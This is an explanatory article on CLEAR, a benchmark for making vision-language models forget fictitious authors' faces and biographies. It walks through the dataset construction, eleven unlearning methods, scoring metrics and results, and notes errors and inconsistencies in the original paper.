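# CLEAR: a benchmark for making vision-language models forget fictitious people

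## What CLEAR tests and how its data were made

CLEAR is a benchmark for machine unlearning, which means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training. Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) created the benchmark in *CLEAR* by adding faces to 200 fictitious authors who already had written biographies. Researchers can train a model that handles both text and images on all 200, try to make it forget a few, and check whether it has lost both their faces and their life stories but retained everything else. The benchmark is unrelated to the CLEAR checklist for papers on radiomics, the numerical analysis of medical images, which Kocak, Baessler and colleagues (2023) set out in *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)*.

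The group, mostly based at Russian institutes such as AIRI and Skoltech, first posted the paper in October 2024 and published it in July 2025 in Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. An earlier version compared 10 unlearning methods and recommended penalizing the size of certain weights to keep models from forgetting too much. In the published version, Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) compare 11 methods and lead with the claim that unlearning text and images together works better than unlearning either alone.

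Dontsov and colleagues also call CLEAR the first open benchmark for unlearning across text and images, and their conference poster adds the qualifier "at the time of publication". The claim depends on the word "open", because Li and colleagues had already built MMUBench, which covers 20 visual concepts including real public figures and cartoon characters. Dontsov and colleagues say that Li's group had not released it. A month after CLEAR, Ma and colleagues posted FIUBench, which pairs synthetic faces with invented health records and criminal histories.

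### Why a model cannot simply delete someone

Under the General Data Protection Regulation's *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, people in the European Union can require an organisation to erase their personal data. In *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, counts this right among the most frequently exercised data protection rights.

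A neural network doesn't store what it knows about a person in one place that can be deleted, like a row in a database. Training adjusts billions of weights a little with every example, so whatever the model has learned about one person is spread over weights that it also uses for everything else. The sure way to remove that information is to retrain the model from scratch without the person's data, which takes far too much computation to do on request. Even a small model like Llama 2 7B, the language model inside the main model that CLEAR tests, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours to train, according to *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023). That is about 21 years on a single GPU.

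Unlearning is an alternative that takes much less compute. Eldan and Russinovich used about one GPU-hour to try to remove the Harry Potter books from that same model. The results looked promising, but other researchers later found that some of the information was still there. Unlearning methods like this therefore need to be tested against a clear definition of success.

The full training data, D, is divided into a forget set, D_F, which holds the data about the people the model should forget, and a retain set, D_R, which holds everything the model should still know. The base model has trained on all of D. The gold model has trained only on D_R, so it shows how a model behaves if it has never seen the forget set. Dontsov and colleagues distinguish two aims for unlearning. Under the strict aim, the unlearned model should behave exactly as the gold model does. The inexact aim requires only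 that the model no longer contain the information, and leaves open how it responds to questions about it. For example, a gold model asked about a person it has never seen will often make a sensible guess from the name and the wording of the question. A model so damaged that it produces gibberish also reveals nothing about the person, but it fails the strict aim because it doesn't behave like the gold model.

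All of this applies to plain language models. A vision-language model adds an image encoder to a language model so that it can answer questions about pictures as well as text. The encoder turns a picture into numbers, a projection layer converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. On their poster, Dontsov and colleagues give the example of an invented crime writer, Aurelio Beltran. A user can type his name and ask who he is, or upload his picture and ask who this is. After successful unlearning, the model should answer "I don't know" to both questions. A method may stop the model from answering one question but not the other, and a text-only benchmark would not detect this.

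### The 200 authors

The written half of CLEAR comes from TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, 4,000 pairs in all. One question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction.

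GPT-4 needed detailed instructions to invent people who differed from one another. In a trial run of 50 authors with a basic prompt, most were born between 1970 and 1980, with many in 1975, and August birthdays were unusually common. The authors had similar university educations and a "magical" style, and their book titles often included words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues then fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and drew words for the book titles from a dataset of real books on Goodreads. The resulting authors were much more varied, though some titles still use the same words. For example, Chukwu Akabueze, the Nigerian writer whom Dontsov and colleagues use as their sample author, has a book called "African Echoes".

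Maini and colleagues used invented authors to stand in for private individuals, the kind of person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. It is hard to define forgetting for a former president or a pop star, because traces of them appear throughout the training data, and removing those traces would do little for privacy. With invented authors, the experimenter also controls exactly how often they appear in the training data.

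They also make the gold model practical to build, which is probably the more important advantage. To build one for a real person, someone would have to find every mention of that person in trillions of words of web text and then repeat the whole pretraining without them. An invented author appears only in the data for fine-tuning, a small extra round of training after pretraining, so the experimenter can make a gold model by fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model on the retain set. Maini and colleagues checked that the model does learn about the invented authors during fine-tuning. Before it, Llama 2 7B's answers overlapped with the reference answers at 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, presumably in good part because the answers reuse words from the questions. Afterward, the overlap was 0.98.

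Dontsov and colleagues report using a total of 84 hours of computing on A100 chips, less than a two-thousandth of what Llama 2 7B took to pretrain. *SALMUBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that match images with text, used more computing for a more thorough comparison, training both a contaminated model and a clean one from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs.

### From biographies to pictures

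To give the fictitious authors faces, Dontsov and colleagues first extracted each author's name, age and ethnicity from the TOFU text. They then made a pool of 2,000 faces with StyleGAN2, a neural network that generates portraits of people who do not exist. The network generated faces in batches of 32. Its discriminator, the component trained to tell generated images from real ones, scored each face for quality, and the researchers kept the best eight from each batch.

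Image classifiers estimated the age, gender and ethnicity of each face, and the researchers chose by hand the one that suited each author best. For Akabueze that meant a man who could pass for a Nigerian of his age. TOFU's authors are on the whole much older than the people StyleGAN2 tends to produce, so the researchers used an editing tool called StyleFeatureEditor to make faces look older. StyleGAN2 builds each face from a list of numbers, and shifting those numbers in a particular direction ages the face. The same shift often added glasses, so the researchers also applied a strong edit in the opposite direction to "glasses", which should remove them from anyone who has them and leave other faces nearly unchanged.

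Each author has 20 facts but only one portrait, so GPT-4 turned each question-answer pair into a description of a scene. PhotoMaker V2, an image generator that can place a given face in a new setting, then drew the scene. Because PhotoMaker needs prompts in a certain form, the researchers replaced the opening sentence of every description with a fixed formula that gives the person's gender and name and adds "old" for anyone over 60. One prompt is for "a real photo of an old man called Jaime Vasquez", with his birth date somewhere in the background and a hint of true crime in the setting.

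That prompt shows how awkward the conversion can be, because a birth date does not look like anything. A viewer can more or less guess which questions led to Akabueze's pictures. In one, he sits in a vintage room with a calendar on the wall, probably because of his date of birth. In another, his parents appear in a mirror behind him in professional clothes, next to a desk sign that reads "Momila", which looks like an image generator's attempt at lettering. He smiles in front of a Lagos market, and he holds a trophy.

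PhotoMaker made eight versions of every scene. Several detectors for AI-generated images rated them, and the most realistic version went into the dataset. GPT-4o then wrote a caption for each picture, using the scene description as a guide.

The captions include biographical facts as well as a name and a view. One of Akabueze's captions mentions that he won the Nigerian Writers Award, and another lists four of his books. The image half of CLEAR thus repeats part of the biography in words, so a method applied only to the pictures and their captions also acts on some of the written facts. This overlap matters for any comparison between forgetting the text and forgetting the images.

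The finished dataset has TOFU's 4,000 text pairs and 3,770 captioned images (rounded down to 3,700 in the abstract), with 15 to 20 images for each author. The image count is 230 short of 4,000 because safeguards in OpenAI's models blocked some requests and because TOFU itself has errors, including an author with no name.

### How real the faces look

Dontsov and colleagues checked the realism of their pictures with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of pictures. An image-recognition network converts each picture into a set of features. FID then measures how much the two collections differ in the averages of their features and in how those features vary together. A lower FID means that the collections are more alike, and zero means that they match on both measures.

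| Comparison | FID |
|---|---|
| CLEAR and one set of real faces | 74.4 |
| CLEAR and another set of real faces | 69.2 |
| The two sets of real faces with each other | 62.1 |

CLEAR's pictures are thus only somewhat further from each collection of real photographs than those collections are from one another, which is fair evidence that the images, taken together, are not wildly unlike photographs. But FID is a coarse measure. If two sets of real faces can be 62 points apart, much of the distance must come from things like cropping, lighting and background, so a difference of 7 or 12 points is hard to interpret. FID also compares whole collections, so it cannot show whether Akabueze at his desk is recognisably the same man as Akabueze in the market, and a test of forgetting faces depends on that. Nor does it show that a model learns or loses a synthetic face the way it would a real one.

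### The four evaluation sets

An unlearning method can forget too little or too much, and CLEAR has four sets of questions to detect both failures. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent of the total), and the main experiments use 20. The retain set covers all the remaining authors.

The other two sets contain nothing from the fine-tuning data. Real Faces has 150 pairs of a celebrity's photograph and name. To choose people who probably appeared in the model's pretraining data, Dontsov and colleagues took a large public collection of celebrity photographs and kept only the celebrities who had ever been on the Forbes Celebrity 100 list. Real World consists of general questions about everyday images that xAI published with a preview of its Grok-1.5 vision model. If scores fall on this set, the unlearning method has damaged the model's general ability to understand images.

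The arrangement follows TOFU, whose question sets get further from the forgotten people, going from other invented authors to real authors to facts about the world. When Maini and colleagues used one common method to make a model forget 10 invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors got worse almost as fast as its answers about the forgotten ones. Its answers about real authors declined less, and its general knowledge hardly changed. A benchmark that tested only general knowledge would therefore have missed most of the harm.

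### The case for synthetic people

CLEAR uses synthetic images instead of photographs of real people, partly because Dontsov and colleagues think a benchmark inspired by the right to be forgotten should not distribute real people's faces. Anyone can also share synthetic images without a licence, and using them would make it easier for a future version to include thousands of people to forget.

The scientific reasons for using fictitious people matter more. A model may have seen a real person's face in pretraining, so researchers can't tell whether a failure to forget comes from the benchmark's data or from older knowledge. With synthetic people, the link between a face and a biography exists only in CLEAR, so a model that still connects the two after unlearning must have learned the connection there. This lets researchers test whether erasing someone's biography also erases the face.

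The argument holds only if the data stay out of pretraining. The dataset is free to download, although Dontsov and colleagues describe the faces as never publicly released, and TOFU's biographies have been public since January 2024. LLaVA, the main model in the paper, is older than both. A newer model may well have been trained on them, and in that case a gold model built from it would not be free of the data to be forgotten.

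Dontsov and colleagues add that current methods have trouble removing even these synthetic faces, and that real faces would be harder still because their variety is uncontrolled. That may well be right, but it also suggests an objection to the benchmark. Facts about invented people that a model learned in a short fine-tuning may be easier to erase than anything it learned in pretraining.

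## Training the model, making it forget and scoring the result

Dontsov and colleagues make the base model by fine-tuning LLaVA, which is built on Llama 2 7B, for three epochs (passes through the data) on the whole dataset. They train the gold model in the same way, but only on the retain set. They then apply an unlearning method to the base model for five epochs and compare the scores of the base, unlearned and gold models on the same questions.

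All this training uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation than full fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, and training changes only those two. A typical square matrix in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 rows and columns, or almost 17 million numbers. At rank 8, the setting in CLEAR, the two thin matrices together have about 65,000.

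Every unlearning method uses the same rank and learning rate (0.00001), which keeps the comparison simple but may suit some methods better than others. Each unlearning update uses two examples, compared with 12 in the original training. If an unlearning epoch is one pass through the forget set of roughly 780 examples, training and unlearning each take about 1,900 updates, and unlearning takes less compute mainly because each update processes fewer examples.

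### Raising the loss on the forget set

Ordinary training lowers the loss, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). A probability of 0.5 means a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 means a loss of 4.6. Gradient ascent reverses the process on the forget set, changing the weights so that the loss rises and the true answers become improbable. Gradient difference does the same but adds ordinary training on the retain set. The quantity to minimise is

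−L(D_F) + λ · L(D_R)

where L is the average loss on a dataset and λ sets how much the retain set counts. With λ at zero, this is plain gradient ascent.

KL minimisation replaces the second term with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The formula in the CLEAR paper averages this penalty over the forget set, which would discourage the model from changing the answers it is supposed to forget. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the sentence beside it mentions the retain set. The original formula by Maini and colleagues also uses the retain set, as does the one in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025).

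Gradient ascent raises a loss that has no upper limit. As Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the gradient in ordinary training shrinks as the model gets an answer right. In gradient ascent, it stays large even after the answer has become improbable, so the weights keep changing. For a simple classifier, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. The model usually collapses, losing its other knowledge along with the target.

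Collapse is easy to recognise in the output. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) ran about 1,000 batches of gradient ascent on harmful answers and then asked the model which language all people in Europe speak. It repeated the word "Answer". Adding retain data helps but doesn't always prevent this. When Maini and colleagues asked a model about an invented author's career after two epochs of KL minimisation, its reply ended in "running running running". *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) found that gradient ascent brought two models close to random guessing on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but substantially lowered their scores on general knowledge.

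Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to slow the process down. Its loss is

(2/β) · average over D_F of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p is the probability that the current model gives to the true answer, p₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a parameter that CLEAR sets to 1. Minimising this loss is equivalent to gradient ascent with a weight of 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β) on each example. At the start, the current model and the reference are the same, so the weight is 1. Once p has fallen to a hundredth of p₀, the weight is about 0.02 (for β = 1), and the example has almost no effect on the update. With this weighting, the drift in the simple classifier grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

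CLEAR's description of NPO differs from the original in two ways. CLEAR's formula has no term for ordinary training on the retain set, which Zhang and colleagues added to get their best results on TOFU. CLEAR also describes the reference as a model fine-tuned to answer "I don't know", whereas Zhang and colleagues use the initial model. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) likewise uses the model trained on the entire dataset as the reference. If the CLEAR experiments did use the "I don't know" model, p₀ was low, so the weight began near 2 and NPO acted like gradient ascent at double strength until p fell to the reference's level.

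### Teaching the model to say "I don't know"

IDK tuning gives the model a new answer to learn. It minimises

L(D_F with "I don't know" answers) + L(D_R)

which is ordinary training on both sets, so nothing in it can run off to infinity. Maini and colleagues used 100 wordings of the refusal.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from chatbot training, where it makes the responses people prefer more likely than the ones they reject. For unlearning, the refusal is the preferred response and the true answer is the rejected one. Maini and colleagues tried the original DPO objective, found it unstable and settled on IDK tuning. Dontsov and colleagues combine DPO with ordinary training on the refusals, but their formula includes no retain data, so nothing in it directly protects the model's knowledge of the other 180 fictitious authors.

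LLMU, the method of Yao and colleagues, adds three terms: gradient ascent on the true answers, training on substitute answers, and a KL penalty on the retain set. Yao and colleagues used random, unrelated responses as the substitutes, which Dontsov and colleagues replaced with "I don't know". Because of the first term, *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies LLMU as a variant of gradient ascent, and LLMU can collapse in the same way.

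The CLEAR paper also prints LLMU's KL penalty with the two models in reverse order. Yao and colleagues chose their order deliberately, because it penalises the new model for giving very low probability to outputs that were likely under the original model. The text beside CLEAR's formula describes Yao and colleagues' order, so this too looks like a misprint.

Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to refuse with IDK or DPO tended to answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions as well. A model that refuses also hasn't necessarily forgotten. It can decline to name an author's genre and still give the true genre a higher probability than any false one. A gold model normally wouldn't refuse, because nobody trained it to.

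### Four other approaches

SCRUB uses two copies of the base model. The teacher stays frozen, and the student learns to agree with it about the retain set and to disagree with it about the forget set. If KL(D) stands for the average divergence between their predictions on a dataset, the loss is

KL(D_R) − KL(D_F) + L(D_R)

The student is trained to differ from the teacher on the forgotten people, but not toward any particular answer. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), which introduced SCRUB, reports that pushing the student away on the forget set also damaged its performance on the retain set. To fix this, SCRUB alternates between one epoch on the forget set and one on the retain set, then adds extra retain epochs at the end. The CLEAR paper gives the objective as a single sum with equal weights and does not mention alternating.

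Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the network. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it for removing hazardous knowledge. At one chosen layer, it pushes the activations (the numbers that the layer passes on) toward a fixed random direction whenever the input comes from the forget set. Later layers then have little to work with. For the retain set, it keeps the activations near their original values:

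‖h(D_F) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(D_R) − h₀(D_R)‖²

Here h and h₀ are the activations of the current and original models, and the squared differences are averaged over the data. The random direction is u, and c sets how far to push the activations along it. CLEAR's formula leaves out α, the weight on the retain set, although the accompanying text mentions it and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) includes it.

Dontsov and colleagues apply RMU at layer 7, as originally recommended. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) instead tunes the layer and how strongly RMU pushes the activations separately. According to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), RMU is risky because it pushes activations without taking account of which features they carry. That could be a particular problem in CLEAR, where the forgotten and retained people are all authors with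 the same kinds of facts.

Selective knowledge negation unlearning (SKU) first makes the problem worse. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, train a "bad" model on the unwanted answers, then subtract the change in its weights from the original:

θ_new = θ_base − (θ_bad − θ_base)

The bad model trains on the unwanted answers and on mismatched ones, while a third term pushes its predictions on normal data away from the original model's. Subtraction is supposed to reverse that damage too. CLEAR repeats the mismatched-answer term in place of the third, so the formula as printed doesn't use the retain set.

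SKU rests on the assumption that if a change to a model's weights teaches it something, an equal change in the opposite direction removes that knowledge. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful answers and subtracting the resulting change left some of the knowledge behind, so they added the other terms. CLEAR's base model has already learned the answers that the bad model is meant to learn, so training the bad model may produce less change to subtract.

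Retain fine-tuning is the simplest of the 11 methods. It minimises L(D_R), the loss on the retain set, in the hope that the model will forget the rest. The model may forget very little, because nothing in this objective trains it to forget the forget set. Retain fine-tuning is a useful baseline because a method that removes no more than it does has hardly unlearned anything.

### Scoring the answers

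Dontsov and colleagues score the models with three measures taken from TOFU. ROUGE-L compares the model's answer with the reference answer by finding the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. TOFU uses the recall version, which divides the length of that series by the length of the reference. For example, one ten-word reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that gives the same sentence but replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance" matches eight of the ten words and scores 0.8, even though it gets the only fact wrong.

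The probability score measures the probability the model assigns to the true answer, whatever it actually writes. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which penalises long answers. For example, ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35. To correct for length, CLEAR takes the root matching the number of tokens, here the tenth, which brings the result back to 0.9. It then treats the question as multiple choice and divides the true answer's probability by the total for all the options. If the model assigns equal probability to four options, the score is 0.25.

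The truth ratio tests whether the model still prefers the truth when the wording changes. GPT-4 rewrote each true answer and made five false versions in a similar form, such as one that gives Montenegro's genre as romance. With P for the length-adjusted probability, the ratio is

R = average P(false versions) / P(true paraphrase)

If the false versions average 0.2 and the true paraphrase gets 0.8, R is 0.25 and the model has clearly retained the answer. If both are at 0.4, R is 1 and the model rates true and false versions equally. R therefore rises as a model forgets. Maini and colleagues report R itself on the forget set, where a high value is the goal. On the other sets they report 1 − R, with a floor of zero, so that a high value means the model has retained the facts.

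This switch probably explains a contradiction between versions of the CLEAR paper. An earlier version describes a higher truth ratio as a sign of better unlearning, and the latest version as a sign of better retention. Only the latest description fits CLEAR's forget metric, where a lower score means less remaining knowledge. ROUGE-L and the probability score both fall as a model forgets, so adding R unchanged would combine them with a number that rises.

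### Combining the scores

The forget metric and the retain metric are each the harmonic mean of the three scores on the relevant set, and a "real" metric does the same for the questions about celebrities and everyday images. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 it is

3 / (1/0.4 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.6) = 0.49

Replace the 0.4 with 0.01 and the result drops to 0.03, while the ordinary average would still be 0.37.

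Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that a high score could not make up for a low one. That works well for knowledge the model should keep, but they did not use it for the forget set. Lower scores are better there, and one very low score can pull the mean down even when the other two are high. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" has a ROUGE-L score near zero, so its forget metric is near zero too, even if the other two scores show that it still prefers the true answers.

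An unlearned model should score close to the gold model on the forget metric, rather than zero, because the gold model's guesses are sometimes right. The gold model scores 0.19 in one of CLEAR's comparisons. A much lower score can be a sign that the unlearned model is producing gibberish, or that it avoids the true answer so consistently that an outsider could work out whom the developers tried to remove.

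### Measuring the distance from the gold model

Forget quality compares the whole distribution of truth ratios on the forget set for the unlearned model and the gold model, because two models can have the same average score and still behave differently from question to question. TOFU uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high p-value means the test did not detect a difference between the models. But the p-value depends on the number of questions as well, so it is an awkward measure of how different two models are.

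Dontsov and colleagues tested the p-value by splitting their data into ten equal parts and training ten models, the first on one part, the second on two, and so on up to a gold model trained on everything. A sensible measure should place models closer to the gold model as their share of the data grows. The p-value was the same for the models trained on 10 and 20 per cent of the data, and it broke the expected order between 60 and 80 per cent. Two ordinary measures of the distance between distributions, Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein, followed the expected order.

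The latest version of CLEAR therefore defines forget quality as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance:

1 − √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

P and Q are the two models' distributions of truth ratios, and M is the average of P and Q. With logarithms to base 2, the score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means the distributions match. The experiment reasonably supports the change, but it varied how much the models had learned and involved no unlearning. A measure can rank those ten models correctly and still separate unlearned models poorly.

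U-LIRA is a stricter test in which an attacker tries to tell data that a model has unlearned from data it was never trained on. It needs at least 128 trained copies of the model, too many for a large language model, so Dontsov and colleagues use it only in a separate experiment with a small face recogniser. For each person in the forget set, they train 64 copies on data that includes the person's face and 64 on data that does not. U-LIRA then compares how likely the recogniser's output would be in each case. They also run U-MIA, an attack that needs less computation because it uses a single classifier for everyone. If unlearning has worked, both attacks should be right about half the time, as they would be by guessing.

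## What the experiments found about forgetting text, images or both

In the main experiment, LLaVA has to forget both the biographies and the pictures of 20 authors. The base model scores 0.35 on the forget metric and the gold model 0.19. A good method should therefore lower the score by about 0.16 and leave the retain metric near 0.51. Dontsov and colleagues report these results:

| Model or method | Forget metric | Retain metric | Real metric | Forget quality |
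|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Gold | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| LLMU | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| IDK tuning | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| SCRUB | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Retain fine-tuning | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| SKU | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| NPO | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
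| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| KL minimisation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.75 |

Gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and RMU all reduce the forget metric to zero, but they also reduce the retain metric to zero and lower the real metric, which covers celebrities and everyday images, by 40 to 50 per cent. NPO keeps only about a quarter of the retain score. Its real metric hardly changes, so most of the damage is to knowledge of the other invented authors.

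IDK tuning, SCRUB and retain fine-tuning cause little harm but almost no forgetting. Two of them leave the forget metric slightly above the base model's. SKU has the worst combination of harm and forgetting, since it loses more than a third of the retain score without lowering the forget metric.

Of the two remaining methods, DPO closes 81 per cent of the gap between the base and gold models (0.13 out of 0.16), and LLMU closes about 63 per cent. DPO's retain score drops only from 0.51 to 0.48, which is a little surprising because its formula includes no retain data.

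The results are much less favourable on forget quality, where none of the 11 methods brought the model closer to the gold model. The base model scores 0.85 before any unlearning, and no method scores higher. DPO and LLMU score 0.84.

LLMU's success also did not extend to a second model. Dontsov and colleagues repeated eight of the methods on Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller vision-language model, without LoRA. The forget metric was 0.40 for the base model and 0.05 for the gold model. LLMU lowered it only to 0.33, slightly worse than retain fine-tuning's 0.32, and cut the real metric from 0.27 to 0.07. DPO was not among the eight methods, so its result comes only from LLaVA.

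### One modality or both

To test whether joint unlearning works best, Dontsov and colleagues started from the same base model and applied each method to the text of the forget set, to its captioned images, or to both. Each cell below gives the forget metric, then the retain metric. The last column repeats the joint scores from the main experiment.

| Method | Text only | Images only | Both | Both, main experiment |
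|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.23 / 0.49 | 0.28 / 0.47 | 0.22 / 0.48 |
| LLMU | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.33 / 0.48 | 0.25 / 0.51 |
| IDK tuning | 0.39 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.33 / 0.46 | 0.33 / 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.29 / 0.51 | 0.24 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.11 / 0.14 |
| KL minimisation | 0.23 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| SCRUB | 0.37 / 0.51 | 0.39 / 0.49 | 0.37 / 0.51 | 0.36 / 0.52 |
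| Retain fine-tuning | 0.37 / 0.51 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.51 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.37 / 0.51 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

For IDK tuning and LLMU, unlearning text and images together gives the lowest forget metric without a collapse, beating images alone by 0.02 and 0.04 respectively. For DPO, unlearning images alone works better than unlearning both on both metrics, and this is the best result in the comparison. NPO forgets a moderate amount when applied to text or images alone but collapses when applied to both. The remaining methods either forget nothing or lose much of what they should retain.

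The last two columns should be nearly the same, because they cover the same methods and data, and the base and gold scores are identical in both experiments. But LLMU scores 0.33 in one and 0.25 in the other, and DPO scores 0.28 and 0.22. Gradient difference destroys the retained knowledge in one experiment and leaves it intact in the other. This last result may be a copying error, since all four of its scores match those of retain fine-tuning in the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain any of these differences. Its discussion of joint unlearning refers readers to the modality comparison but quotes the scores from the main experiment.

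The differences between the joint scores matter because they are larger than the measured advantage of using both modalities. For LLMU, that advantage is 0.04, but the two joint scores are 0.08 apart. For DPO, one joint score, 0.22, is slightly better than the 0.23 for images alone, but the other, 0.28, is worse. Without repeated runs, the paper's claim that joint unlearning works best is not established.

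The results more consistently suggest that unlearning text alone is not enough. After text-only unlearning, DPO, LLMU and IDK tuning all have forget metrics of 0.39 or more, above the base model's 0.35. NPO is the exception, lowering the metric to 0.29 without any loss on the retain set.

But at least two of the three parts of the forget metric depend on image tasks. Dontsov and colleagues compute the probability score from multiple-choice questions about pictures and the truth ratio from picture captions. A method could therefore erase much of what the model says in reply to a typed name and improve its score only a little. Image-only unlearning also benefits from the biographical facts in the captions.

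Separate scores for questions with an image and text-only questions would help, because the two can be very different. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning on things models already knew from pretraining, such as real people and landmarks. After unlearning with RMU, LLaVA's accuracy on classification questions with an image fell from 74.9 to 4.5 per cent, but on the text-only versions it fell only from 79.9 to 74.1. Gradient difference brought both below 5 per cent.

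### Do separate text and face models predict the outcome?

Dontsov and colleagues tested whether an unlearning method's results on a plain language model and a face recogniser predict its results on a vision-language model. If they did, there would be less need for a benchmark like CLEAR. They ran unlearning on Llama 2 7B with TOFU's text, and on ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, with CLEAR's faces. They ranked the methods by how much each made the model forget and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation with the vision-language results was 0.705 for text and 0.205 for faces. They concluded that results on text or images alone poorly predict results on a vision-language model.

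The comparison is too small to support that. It covers six methods for text and five for faces, because IDK tuning has no equivalent in a face recogniser. The p-values are 0.118 for text and 0.741 for faces, though not every version of the paper includes them. With five methods, an exact test reaches the usual 0.05 threshold only if the rankings match perfectly or are perfectly reversed. With six, it takes a correlation of about 0.89. The experiment therefore has too few methods to show whether the predictor is useful. The text correlation of 0.705 would be fairly strong if it held up with more methods.

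On text alone, Llama 2 7B has a forget metric of 0.42 before unlearning, and its gold model scores 0.24. RMU raises the metric to 0.59, so it didn't cause forgetting on text, although Dontsov and colleagues describe it as striking a good balance there and then failing on the vision-language model. IDK tuning is a better example of a method that fails to transfer, since it matches the gold model exactly on text but reaches only 0.33 on LLaVA, close to that model's score before unlearning. Its success on text also depends on the language model. On Mistral 7B, it ends at 0.45, barely below the 0.47 for retain fine-tuning.

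Recomputing the text correlation from the printed forget scores gives about −0.27, not the published 0.705. This is mainly because RMU's score of zero on LLaVA ranks it first there, even though it ruined the model. Moving RMU to last place raises the correlation to 0.64. But LLMU collapsed in the text-only test, where its retain metric fell from 0.26 to 0.03. Moving it to last place in that test as well lowers the correlation to 0.09.

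The face result depends just as heavily on one method. The ResNet-18 recognises 100 per cent of the people in the forget set before unlearning, and the gold model recognises 15 per cent. The comparison lists SCRUB at 43 per cent, but that score comes from a variant made for face recognition, which compares the network's internal representations of faces instead of its output probabilities. Ordinary SCRUB, the method used on LLaVA, leaves accuracy at 99.7 per cent. The correlation calculated from the printed scores is 0.3 with the variant and 0.9 with ordinary SCRUB, or 0.4 if RMU is again ranked last because it collapsed.

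The face experiment is more informative about how hard faces are to remove. The SCRUB variant and Twins gave the best results without much loss of performance on other people. Twins trains the recogniser to respond to a forgotten picture as the original model responded to altered copies of it, and it reduced accuracy on the forget set to 50 per cent. The simpler attack, U-MIA, scored 0.57 against the SCRUB variant and 0.54 against Twins, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. U-LIRA, a stronger attack, scored 0.71 and 0.73, so detectable traces of the faces remained.

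### Does forgetting carry over between modalities?

Dontsov and colleagues present their findings partly as an answer to Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), who argued in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* that text-only unlearning can be enough. They reasoned that pictures and text both pass through the language model, so a change there should affect answers to both. To stop LLaVA from giving harmful answers, they updated only its language model, using a loss much like LLMU's.

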